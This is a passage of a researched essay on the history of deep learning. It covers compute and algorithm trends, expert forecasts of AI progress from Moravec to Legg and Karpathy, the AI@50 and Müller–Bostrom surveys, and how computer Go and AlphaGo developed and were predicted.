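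The series records how much compute people chose to use, which can be far less than was available. Success attracted money, so some of the acceleration must be a result of the breakthrough. Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden jump around 2010, and their results hardly changed when they moved the start of the new era to 2012. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 and attributes most of the growth to increased spending. Its 2024 update, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, found that growth of four to five times a year had continued.

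The contribution of ideas is harder to measure. Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated it by measuring how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019 the amount had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same calculation 11 times cheaper over those years. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the work, concluded that algorithms had contributed more than hardware efficiency on tasks that attracted heavy investment.

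That comparison covers only the price of a calculation, and researchers were also buying many more calculations. Growth of 4.4 times a year for seven years multiplies compute by about 32,000. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that algorithms and compute had contributed about equally to progress on ImageNet. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, but their range ran from four months to 25, which includes the 16-month figure.

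These measurements start in 2012, so they don't cover how fast algorithms improved earlier, but they do show how much compute better ideas could have replaced. With the 44-fold saving, the 1999 desktop in the table would have matched AlexNet in about eight months instead of 30 years. A student could have done that, but would have needed 1.2 million labelled photographs and a method that researchers did not find until 2019.

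### Whether it could have happened earlier

Speech recognition helps to separate the effect of data from the effect of compute. Texas Instruments recorded the Switchboard telephone calls in the early 1990s, and laboratories had used them for years before a deep network cut the error by a third in 2011. The MNIST set of handwritten digits was more than a decade old when a plain network on a graphics card set a record on it in 2010. In both cases the labelled data already existed, and networks overtook other methods soon after programmable graphics cards became cheap. ImageNet was essential for photographs, but a shortage of labelled data cannot explain the timing in all three fields.

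Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) generalizes this pattern, arguing that an idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its day, even if it is no better than its rivals. LeCun's *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) had made the milder point that the available hardware and software had greatly influenced research on neural networks. Luck certainly played a part, since Nvidia had designed its cards for video games. But the cards also helped a rival method. In 2008 Bryan Catanzaro and two colleagues published a way to train support vector machines on them, and support vector machines still lost to neural networks. Hardware luck therefore explains when the breakthrough happened better than it explains why neural networks won. It also leaves open whether some other neglected method would have done as well on chips that suited it.

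The pseudonymous writer gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, thinks the breakthrough could not have come earlier. He accepts that someone with the right techniques could have produced impressive results on existing supercomputers. But finding those techniques took many failed attempts, and nobody would fund those on a supercomputer without seeing results first. A few unfashionable researchers could afford to keep trying until something worked only once a single graphics card was enough. On this view, inventing backpropagation in the 1950s would have changed little. Even connections that skip layers, the basis of the 2015 residual networks, had appeared in the 1980s without any effect.

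Karpathy's improved digit reader would have taken 12 days to train in 1989, so a researcher with one workstation could have tried 30 versions in a year. On the laptop, 30 versions take about three hours. With only 30 attempts a year, a researcher would probably not have found the right combination of dropout, image shifts and step sizes, especially as some of these changes slow training and one of Karpathy's changes increased the test error when used on its own.

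The opposing view is that someone with money and conviction could have broken this circle. People did try in the 1980s. An insider told Web of Stories that people used Thinking Machines' highly parallel computers for neural networks, but that the machines were "thousands of times too slow". At even a thousandth of the speed of AlexNet's two graphics cards, one training run would take 15 years. By 1997 the fastest computer was no longer too slow, and by mid-2005 every computer on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest exceeded a trillion operations a second on the list's benchmark.

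Understanding AI argues that collecting the photographs would have been hugely expensive before Google and Amazon Mechanical Turk existed. Checking them would have been affordable. At the pace Li and Deng had assumed for ImageNet, checking 1,000 categories would have taken about 4,200 hours, or a year's work for two people. But somebody would first have had to find 10 million candidate pictures, and Google's image search opened only in 2001.

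A breakthrough on photographs therefore looks technically possible around 2005, but not in the early 1990s. A sponsor would have had to give months of supercomputer time to a method that most experts had dismissed, and then keep paying when the first attempts failed. Gwern is probably right that this was unlikely, but he goes too far in calling the trap intrinsic to the approach. Governments and companies have paid for long shots before, and the breakthrough came about seven years after it seems to have become possible.

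## What experts had predicted

Before 2012, almost nobody published an exact forecast of what neural networks would achieve. People wrote instead about how accurate a program could become on one set of photographs, or about when machines would match humans. A few of these statements have dates, and they are better evidence than recollections from after the outcome was known.

### Two forecasts about images

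In 2011 Andrej Karpathy spent a weekend sorting 400 of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into its ten categories by hand, and got about 94% right. He wrote in *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011) that the best program, by Adam Coates and colleagues, got about 80% right. Their program grouped small patches of the training images into 4,000 groups and used each photograph's similarity to those groups as its features. When Karpathy ran the method with 1,600 groups, he got 77%. When he replaced the groups with random patches from the training images, he got 74%, so learning the groups had added only three percentage points.

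Karpathy thought "it will be hard to go above 80%". He had looked up the most similar training images for various test images, and concluded that 50,000 photographs were too few to cover all the poses and angles in the test. He still suspected that improvements were possible up to about 85 to 90%, depending on how wrong he was about the shortage of data.

By February 2012 IDSIA's networks had reached 88.8%, near the top of the range Karpathy had predicted. In 2015 he added a note that his prediction was "way off", because the best programs had reached 95%. That was close to his own score, which could easily be off by two points either way because it was based on only 400 images. Few forecasts from the period are this easy to check, since he named a number and a dataset.

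Karpathy's better-known forecast is much harder to score. *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012) appeared on 22 October 2012, ten days after Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence. It discusses a photograph of Barack Obama secretly pressing his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. To get the joke, a viewer has to notice that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, and know that a scale measures force. The viewer also has to work out that the man cannot see the foot behind him and will be confused by the reading, and that the people watching find this funny. Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with this task, and concluded that "we are very, very far and this depresses me".

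Karpathy gave no date, so nobody can say whether he was wrong about how far the field had to go. But he also doubted the argument, made by some people, that lots more data and a clever learning algorithm would be enough. He thought they were missing many crucial pieces, and he suspected that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) described a transformer that had no body, accepted images as well as text, and had learned mainly by predicting the next piece of a document. The report also calls GPT-4 less capable than people in many real-world situations, so it does not show that the program understood scenes like the one in the Obama photograph as a person does. That photograph is now a poor test, because a program trained on the web may have read Karpathy's explanation of it.

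### "A few thousand years"

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, made a much more extreme statement in a 2009 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expected machines to exceed human intelligence within one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end. Aaronson said that "a few thousand years seems more reasonable to me". The quotation comes from *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on*, a transcript made by volunteers for Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and announced in MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013).

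He based this on the record of the previous 50 years. According to a famous story, researchers in the 1960s had considered computer vision a summer project for an undergraduate, but it turned out to be extremely hard. He described the number as a way of saying that his "uncertainty is in the exponent", meaning that the wait could be hundreds of years or tens of thousands.

Yudkowsky replied that someone who is really this uncertain should expect the wait to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. His answer follows if every order of magnitude for the total wait is equally likely beforehand and the present is a random moment within the wait. If t years have passed, the chance that the total exceeds kt years is 1/k. Researchers had been working on AI for about 53 years in 2009, which gives an even chance of success within another 53 years. The chance of a further 2,000 years or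 more is 53/2,053, or less than 3%.

Aaronson objected that nobody can spread probability evenly over all exponents, since there are infinitely many. This is mathematically correct, but his own range started at hundreds of years and left out decades. He allowed that a small group working in secret might succeed within 20 years, but added that he did not expect technology to develop that way. Yudkowsky then suggested that the figure reflected how hard the problem felt, and Aaronson said this was "basically correct". It would therefore be unfair to treat the statement as a calculated forecast.

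In 2023, after critics on Twitter had dug up the conversation, Aaronson wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that he had been wrong not to take the prospect of rapid change more seriously. In his defence, he pointed out that Yudkowsky had not expected progress to come from making neural networks larger either. Yudkowsky does say in the transcript that he considers AI mostly "a question of software rather than hardware".

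### What the surveys asked

Aaronson's pessimism was common. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers asked participants when, at the earliest, machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". The audience included many prominent researchers, as well as graduate students and a few theoreticians.

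Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, published these answers together with a larger survey of their own from 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and which research approaches might contribute the most to this. They received 170 replies from 549 people. The PT-AI website, which presents the survey's results, gives these shares for some of the 17 options:

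| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods completely unknown at present | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

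Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked, and the shares for all 17 options add up to about 474%, so the average respondent chose nearly five. Choosing cognitive science therefore did not mean dismissing neural networks, which came fourth, with almost twice as many votes as logic and only about 14 fewer than cognitive science.

The respondents were also not a cross-section of AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups:

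| Group | Asked | Replied |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on general AI and its risks | 111 | 72 |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | about 250 | 26 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 |

Two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Most of the philosophy group did no technical work. Members of the general AI group did, but they were already committed to building machines with general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups in their choice of approaches, except that 46% of the general AI group and none of the most cited authors chose simulating a whole brain. Only 29 of the most cited authors replied, so the survey could have missed a large difference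 in how often the groups chose neural networks.

The emails went out between November 2012 and May 2013, after AlexNet had won, so the answers are not strictly forecasts made before the breakthrough. They also concern machines that can do most jobs, so a respondent could have expected networks to win every image contest for a decade and still have thought that cognitive science mattered more in the long run.

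A question about combining large networks, large datasets and fast hardware would have been more informative, because that combination worked. Based on the published shares, anywhere from 0% to 35.5% of respondents could have chosen all three.

### Forecasts that came closer

Predicting when machines will become capable is different from predicting that larger neural networks will make them so. Several people did reasonably well at one of these predictions.

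Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecasts on hardware. In a 1998 article he estimated that the human retina detects edges and movements about 10 million times a second, and that a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions a second. He predicted that "the required hardware will be available in cheap machines in the 2020s". This was a good forecast, since a gaming card that Nvidia released in 2022 could perform up to about 8 × 10^13 operations a second.

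The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed by about 2020, but graphics cards in that price range were still hundreds of times slower then. He also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through conversation. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on this prediction.

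Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed is 200 times Moravec's, yet both men arrived at dates around the 2020s, so their agreement supports the method less than it appears to. Neither calculation specifies what program the computer should run, and Kurzweil expected engineers to get much of the software by studying the brain in increasing detail. Aaronson counts him among the few who foresaw what happened, but thought his other dates, such as 2045 for the Singularity, were too precise to come from any sound method. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote in a comment on Aaronson's post that he found Kurzweil's reasoning thin, but admitted that Kurzweil's past predictions had been more accurate than his own.

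On 7 December 2009, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, published his yearly forecast of human-level AI in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). His most likely year was 2025, his average was 2028, and his 90% range was 2018 to 2036. In a passage that the blogger Al Fin (2009) quotes in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, Legg also guessed that within ten years "deep belief networks, temporal graphical models, liquid computation models, slow feature analysis etc." would produce models powerful enough to do the work of the cortex.

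This is impressive for 2009, when few people outside the small deep learning community expected much of deep belief networks, the pretrained networks that Hinton had introduced three years earlier. But Legg named them as one of four items in a list that ended in "etc.", and the networks that won in 2012 used no pretraining. He also thought that computer power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was finding the right algorithms. Al Fin replied that human intelligence is not algorithmic at all.

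On 31 December 2011 Legg left his dates unchanged and added a shorter-term forecast. He expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019 separate networks could do each of these things. The closest single system was Gato, built in 2022 by DeepMind, the company Legg helped to run. Gato could play Atari games, describe images, chat and move a robot arm, but could not process sound. By that measure, Legg's forecast was about two years too early.

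In a 2006 paper, Jürgen Schmidhuber observed that the intervals between the most notable events in human history had been shrinking, "apparently converging to zero within the next few decades". He then asked whether this was just an effect of how people remember the past, which is a good reason not to treat it as a firm forecast. In 2010, he and his colleagues concluded from their neural network's record on handwritten digits that better hardware might matter more than better algorithms. That was probably the closest anyone came before 2012 to predicting what happened, but they gave no date and no figure for performance on photographs.

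Hinton and LeCun were confident in the method. LeCun showed this in his talks of 2007 and 2008, and Hinton showed it by advising people to buy graphics cards. Both were right about the direction, but neither predicted how accurate a network would be on ImageNet, and Hinton wrongly thought that networks needed unlabelled images.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*). In such a computer, "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions", and components work together in groups. That is a fair description of a hidden layer of a neural network, although today's networks run as programs on digital chips. Two years later, Shannon wrote that he did not expect spectacular results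 from simulated nerve nets within a decade or two.

| Who | When | What they said | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1998 | Cheap machines will have the computing power of a brain in the 2020s | Correct by his estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A $1,000 computer will match the brain by about 2020; a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 | The hardware fell far short of his figure; the 2029 deadline is still ahead |
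| AI@50 participants | 2006 | 100 of 123 expected full human intelligence in more than 50 years or never | Open |
| Aaronson | 2009 | Human-level AI may take a few thousand years | Open, but he called himself wrong in 2023 |
| Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI most likely in 2025, with a 90% range of 2018 to 2036 | No agreed date; the range is still open |
| Schmidhuber and colleagues | 2010 | Hardware may matter more than algorithms | Graphics cards made AlexNet possible two years later |
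| Karpathy | 2011 | CIFAR-10 accuracy may rise to 85–90% | 95% by 2015 |
| Legg | 2011 | A learned "proto-AGI" within eight years | Roughly met in 2022 |
| Karpathy | October 2012 | Computer vision is "really, really far away" from understanding a scene | No date to check; networks that take images and text were in use by 2023 |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–13 | Even odds by 2040 (median) of machines that can do most jobs | Open |

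### Surprise reported afterwards

In 2017, Jitendra Malik recalled that before AlexNet, mainstream computer vision researchers, including himself, did not think neural networks could compete with hand-designed features. This is a recollection, but it is more credible because it does not flatter him and fits the absence of deep networks from the first two ImageNet contests. Malik had not claimed that networks could never work, and he changed his mind when he saw the evidence he had asked Hinton for.

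In his 2023 post, Aaronson asked his readers whether they had foreseen the boom in generative AI back in 2010, and many more people admitted that they had not. The learning theorist Mikhail Belkin answered "Of course not". He and his colleagues had thought they understood learning theory fairly well, and it implied that no method could bring such progress "in the foreseeable future". He thought radically new methods could take 100 or even 1,000 years. Ernest Davis, an AI researcher at New York University, had not foreseen the boom in 2010, 2016 or 2019.

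These answers concern programs such as ChatGPT. Someone who expected in 2010 that networks would learn to recognise photographs could still have been astonished by ChatGPT, so the answers are only indirect evidence about the breakthrough of 2012. Aaronson also recalled thinking in 2014 that a chatbot trained on all the internet's text should be far better than existing ones. He assumed the experts had a good reason for not trying it. If he had published the idea then, people would now cite it as one of the better forecasts of the period.

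### How much the record leaves out

Muehlhauser, who reviewed the history of AI forecasting for a charitable funder, found only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power. Contractors working with MIRI had assembled the main collection Muehlhauser studied. About 70% of its 65 forecasts came from early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He suspected that people with contacts in machine learning would have found quite different forecasts.

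Even a correct date is weak evidence of insight in such a collection of forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 forecasts and could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had failed. The most common answer was that AI lay 15 to 25 years ahead. Legg's dates, 2025 and 2028, were 16 and 19 years ahead when he wrote, so he would have reached much the same dates by giving the most common answer. His guess about methods is better evidence of insight than his dates are.

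Nobody seems to have systematically asked vision or speech researchers in 2010 what error rate they expected in five years, or how much of the progress would come from neural networks. People made more specific predictions about the board game Go. For most other tasks, we have only the predictions that someone happened to write down, and readers are more likely to repeat a striking error than a dull forecast that came true. Karpathy's guess of 85 to 90% is easy to find because he published it and corrected it himself, but we do not know how many of his colleagues would have guessed 95%.

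## Computer Go, where forecasts can be checked against the result

Go, a two-player board game, offers a good check on forecasts about AI because several people predicted when a program would beat the best players, and in March 2016 a program did. Go players also use ratings and handicaps, so we can measure how fast programs were improving before then.

### Why search failed, and what Monte Carlo tree search changed

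Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* puts the number of possible games at 250^150, or about 10^360. Chess has about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 moves per game, which gives about 10^123 possible games.

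No computer can search all 10^123 chess games either, so the size of Go was only part of the difficulty. Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and then score the position with a formula, which might count a queen as nine pawns and a rook as five. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored 200 million positions a second. Nobody found a good formula for Go. All stones are alike, and whether a group of them is strong or doomed can depend on a fight that ends 50 moves later. Faster processors therefore did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

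In 2006 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, introduced Monte Carlo tree search. The program evaluates a position by playing the game to the end many times with largely random moves, since a finished game is easy to score. If Black wins 550 of 1,000 such games after one move and 480 after another, the first move is probably better.

These averages mislead when the opponent has a single good reply, because random play usually misses it. The program therefore keeps a tree of the moves it has tried and starts each new playout by choosing moves from the tree. A rule called UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the same year, picks the move with the highest value of w + C√(ln N/n), where w is the share of playouts the move has won, n is how often the program has tried it, N is the number of playouts from that position, and C is a constant. With C = 0.5, a move that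 has won 60 of 100 playouts gets 0.60 + 0.11 = 0.71, and a move that has won 5 of 10 gets 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84. The program tries the second move next because it has less evidence about that move. As playouts accumulate, the program devotes more of them to the strongest moves for both sides, including that single good reply. Many processors can run playouts at once, so Go programmers now had a use for more hardware.

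### The trend before AlphaGo

The weaker player in a Go game can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. Amateurs rise through grades called kyu and then dan, which are about one handicap stone apart. Professional dan grades are only about a third of a stone apart.

In an annual challenge in the 1990s, the best program played strong young players, mostly trainee professionals. The handicap at which a program could win fell from 17 stones in 1991 to 11 in 1997. These results overstated the programs' strength, because anyone who studied their weaknesses could do much better against them. In 1998 Martin Müller, an amateur 5 dan, gave the program Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and still won.

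Randomised playouts made programs harder to exploit. The following games come from the list of matches on computer-go.info:

| Date | Professional | Program | Handicap | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | MoGo | 9 stones | Program |
| December 2008 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Crazy Stone | 7 | Program |
| August 2011 | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | Zen | 5 | Program |
| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | Zen | 4 | Program |
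| March 2014 | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | 4 | Program |
| March 2015 | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | 3 | Professional |
| February 2016 | Atsushi Ida, 8 dan | Zen | 4 | Program |

The handicap fell from nine stones to four in less than four years, then stayed near four stones for another four years. Single games are noisy evidence, and the hardware varied from an eight-core computer to MoGo's 3,200 cores, but ratings from an online Go server show much the same early trend. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that Zen had gained close to one dan a year on that server since 2009.

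### What people predicted

In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. The best program was then about 14 grades below the top professionals. If programs had been assumed to improve by one grade a year, they would have been expected to catch up around 2011. This crude estimate would have missed the actual date, 2016, by about five years, while Hut's missed it by about eighty.

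Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, predicted in 2007 that a machine could reach world-champion level at Go within ten years. He got the date right, but he expected the machine to win by brute-force search, as Deep Blue had at chess.

At a June 2012 gathering of computer scientists to mark the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, someone asked the audience when computers would beat the best Go players, calling out periods in ten-year steps from the longest to the shortest. Only one person chose "less than 10 years", and people laughed. But the vote was open to the whole audience, not only the 33 Turing Award winners due to attend, and many people never raised a hand. Several people chose ten years, and some may have meant "within ten years". Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, had just told the audience how over-optimistic his colleagues had once been about chess. The episode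 suggests the audience was pessimistic, but it doesn't provide a usable average forecast.

A textbook published the same year, *Reinforcement Learning: State-of-the-Art*, doubted that learning from rewards would work well for Go. Its last chapter said that a value function, which estimates who will win from a given position, was very hard to represent and learn accurately, and it called for fast new methods that could do this. The chapter correctly identified what was missing but did not predict when such methods would arrive.

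The most-quoted forecast was Coulom's, in *Wired* in May 2014, two months after Crazy Stone beat Yoda with a four-stone handicap. Asked when a machine would win without a handicap, he said "I think maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. That July, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) were more hopeful in *Go-bot, Go*, and pointed to randomised search as the way to master the game.

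DeepMind's expectations leaked on a Go players' forum, apparently in 2015. In *Go and AI*, Charles Matthews posted that Go would be solved, as a problem for AI, by about 2016, and attributed this to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Matthews then explained that the wording was his own and that the only clear prediction was of "dramatic progress in level". Hassabis was running the project, so he had information that other forecasters lacked.

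### How AlphaGo worked

In 2014 two teams independently trained deep convolutional networks to choose Go moves (Chessprogramming wiki). *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that combined such networks with tree search.

They began with a policy network of 13 layers, which takes in the board as a 19 × 19 image. For each point, the input includes simple facts such as the colour of any stone there and how many empty points its group touches. The network outputs a probability for every legal move. They trained it on almost 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs, until it predicted the human move in 57% of new positions. The best result from any other group was 44%.

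Next, they had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, gradient descent made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After about 1.3 million games, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games per move. The best earlier network had won 11% against Pachi.

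The third step was a value network, which estimates the winner from a position. This was the task that the 2012 textbook had called so difficult. When trained on complete human games, the network overfitted. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised the results of particular games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

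During a game, the tree search uses both networks. At each position it picks the move with the highest Q + u, where Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The bonus u is 5P√M/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and M is the total number of tries for all moves in that position. After 100 tries, a move with P = 0.4 that the search has tried 60 times has a bonus of 0.33. A move with P = 0.1 and nine tries has a bonus of 0.5, so the search picks it over the first if their averages are equal. A move with P = 0.001 has a bonus of only 0.05 even if the search has never tried it, so the policy network's low probabilities keep the search from spending time on most of the 250 legal moves.

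When the search reaches a new position, the value network scores it, and a much faster, cruder policy plays one game from there to the end. AlphaGo averages the two results. If the value network gives 0.3 and the quick game is a win, the position scores (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65. The program passes this score back up the tree, and when time runs out it plays the move it has tried most often.

The search worked better with the policy network trained on human games than with the stronger version trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a wider range of promising moves, while self-play had focused the network on a single best one. Self-play therefore helped mainly by producing the value network.

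### The matches, and learning without human games

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan, five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full board without a handicap. It ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics cards. Fan won two of five informal games with shorter time limits, but both sides had agreed that only the formal games would count.

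Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, studied the formal games and predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. But DeepMind had greatly improved the program by the time of the match in Seoul in March 2016, when it used 48 of Google's own chips for neural networks, and AlphaGo won 4–1. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that commentators first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, though it helped to win the game about a hundred moves later.

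AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, started with random play and used no human games. It used a single residual network to propose moves and evaluate positions, with no quick playouts. Search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none, running on 4 chips while the older version used 48. It needed less hardware only for playing, however. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) cites OpenAI's estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet.

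### Was AlphaGo a decade early?

Silver and Hassabis wrote in *AlphaGo* (January 2016) that experts had predicted it would take "at least another 10 years" for a computer to beat an elite professional. The DeepMind team made a similar claim in its scientific paper, citing three works from 2000, 2002 and 2014. Anyone who said "at least a decade" in 2000 or 2002 was right. In the 2014 work, the *Wired* article, Coulom said "maybe ten years", not "at least".

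In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published the day before the Lee match, Miles Brundage argued that the surprise was exaggerated. He knew of no rigorous attempt to ask Go-programming experts for forecasts. He and others had publicly disputed Coulom's view before AlphaGo appeared. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, had told him that superhuman Go would take at most five years. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the progress of Go programs and expected them to overtake people in four years.

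Brundage also thought the jump in strength was smaller than it looked. Zen and Facebook's darkforest had both improved quickly in the preceding months by adding neural networks. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while rivals had one or two, and AlphaGo used far more hardware than any earlier program. He pointed out that AlphaGo with a single graphics card was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone.

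We can test the hardware argument with the Elo ratings that Silver and colleagues published. On this scale, a lead of 230 points means winning 79% of games and corresponds to about one amateur dan.

| Program | Ordinary processors | Graphics cards | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
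| AlphaGo | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |

Brundage is right about the version with one card, but that version had two seconds per move while Crazy Stone had five. With two cards, AlphaGo was 809 points ahead of Crazy Stone, or about three and a half dan. Grace found that doubling a Go program's compute added roughly 100 points, with diminishing returns. If we count a graphics card as 50 ordinary processors, the two-card machine had between four and five times Crazy Stone's compute, which would add about 220 points. Better methods would then account for the remaining lead of almost 600 points, or two and a half dan. The huge cluster was only 250 points stronger than the eight-card version, which fits the finding in *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware brought at best linear growth in its Elo rating.

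His argument works better for training. DeepMind trained the networks on 50 graphics cards for about 29 days, which would have taken a hobbyist with one card four years. But other programmers soon caught up without a comparable cluster. In March 2016 Zen beat a 9-dan professional with a three-stone handicap. Later that year, running on a single machine with four graphics cards, it won one of three games against the 9-dan Chikun Cho with no handicap. That was a gain of about three stones within a year, after four years with almost none. DeepMind had published its methods in January 2016, so the gain probably came more from those methods than from hardware.

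Whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend depends on where the trend line starts. In March 2012 programs were about three and a half stones behind the best professionals, which is what a four-stone handicap is worth. At one stone a year, they would have drawn level in September 2015, a month before the Fan match, which is why Yamashita's forecast was so good. But Zen's best server rank rose only from 5 dan in mid-2012 to 6 dan in 2015. At that rate, a third of a dan per year, the same gap would have taken about ten years to close, so Coulom's guess was a fair reading of recent progress. This extrapolation also contradicts Brundage, who doubted that any would have given ten years or more.

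Coulom had invented the method that was stalling, and he spoke a few months before the first strong results from deep networks in Go. Bowling and Hassabis made their forecasts after those results and came much closer. Even with a rating scale and dozens of recorded games, a long trend could predict only the date, to within a few years. Yamashita's line did not show that neural networks would return programs to it.

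## Why the forecasts failed

Few people who made wrong forecasts recorded their reasoning. Most explanations of why experts missed the rise of neural networks date from after 2012, and some come from the people who were wrong. These explanations can be checked against the forecasts that survive from the time.

### Comparing methods at small scale

Suppose a laboratory compares two ways of recognising images. Method A uses hand-designed features, and its error after training on N examples is 0.5 · N^(−0.05). Method B learns its own features, and its error is 2 · N^(−0.20). These formulas are invented, but they have the same general shape as the scaling laws researchers later measured. Each tenfold increase in examples cuts A's error by 11% and B's by 37%.

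| Training examples | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

A laboratory with a thousand examples is right to use A but would be wrong to conclude that A is better in general, because the two methods have equal error at about 10,000 examples, and B makes half as many mistakes as A at a million. The first two rows are enough to predict this, provided that both errors keep following their formulas. B's error falls from twice A's in the first row to 1.4 times A's in the second, and another drop by the same factor would make the two errors equal.

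The history of photograph recognition fits this fairly well. Hand-designed features gave the best results on Caltech 101, which had about 9,000 images, and a network gave the best results on ImageNet, which had 1.2 million. Speech recognition fits less well. Deep networks removed 16% of the errors with 24 hours of training speech, 33% with 309 hours and only 9% with 1,400 hours. The tasks differed, so these figures neither support nor refute the idea. Karpathy's forecast for CIFAR-10 failed even though the dataset never grew. Researchers exceeded the forecast with larger networks, better techniques and more compute, so the example applies here only if N stands for something other than the number of photographs.

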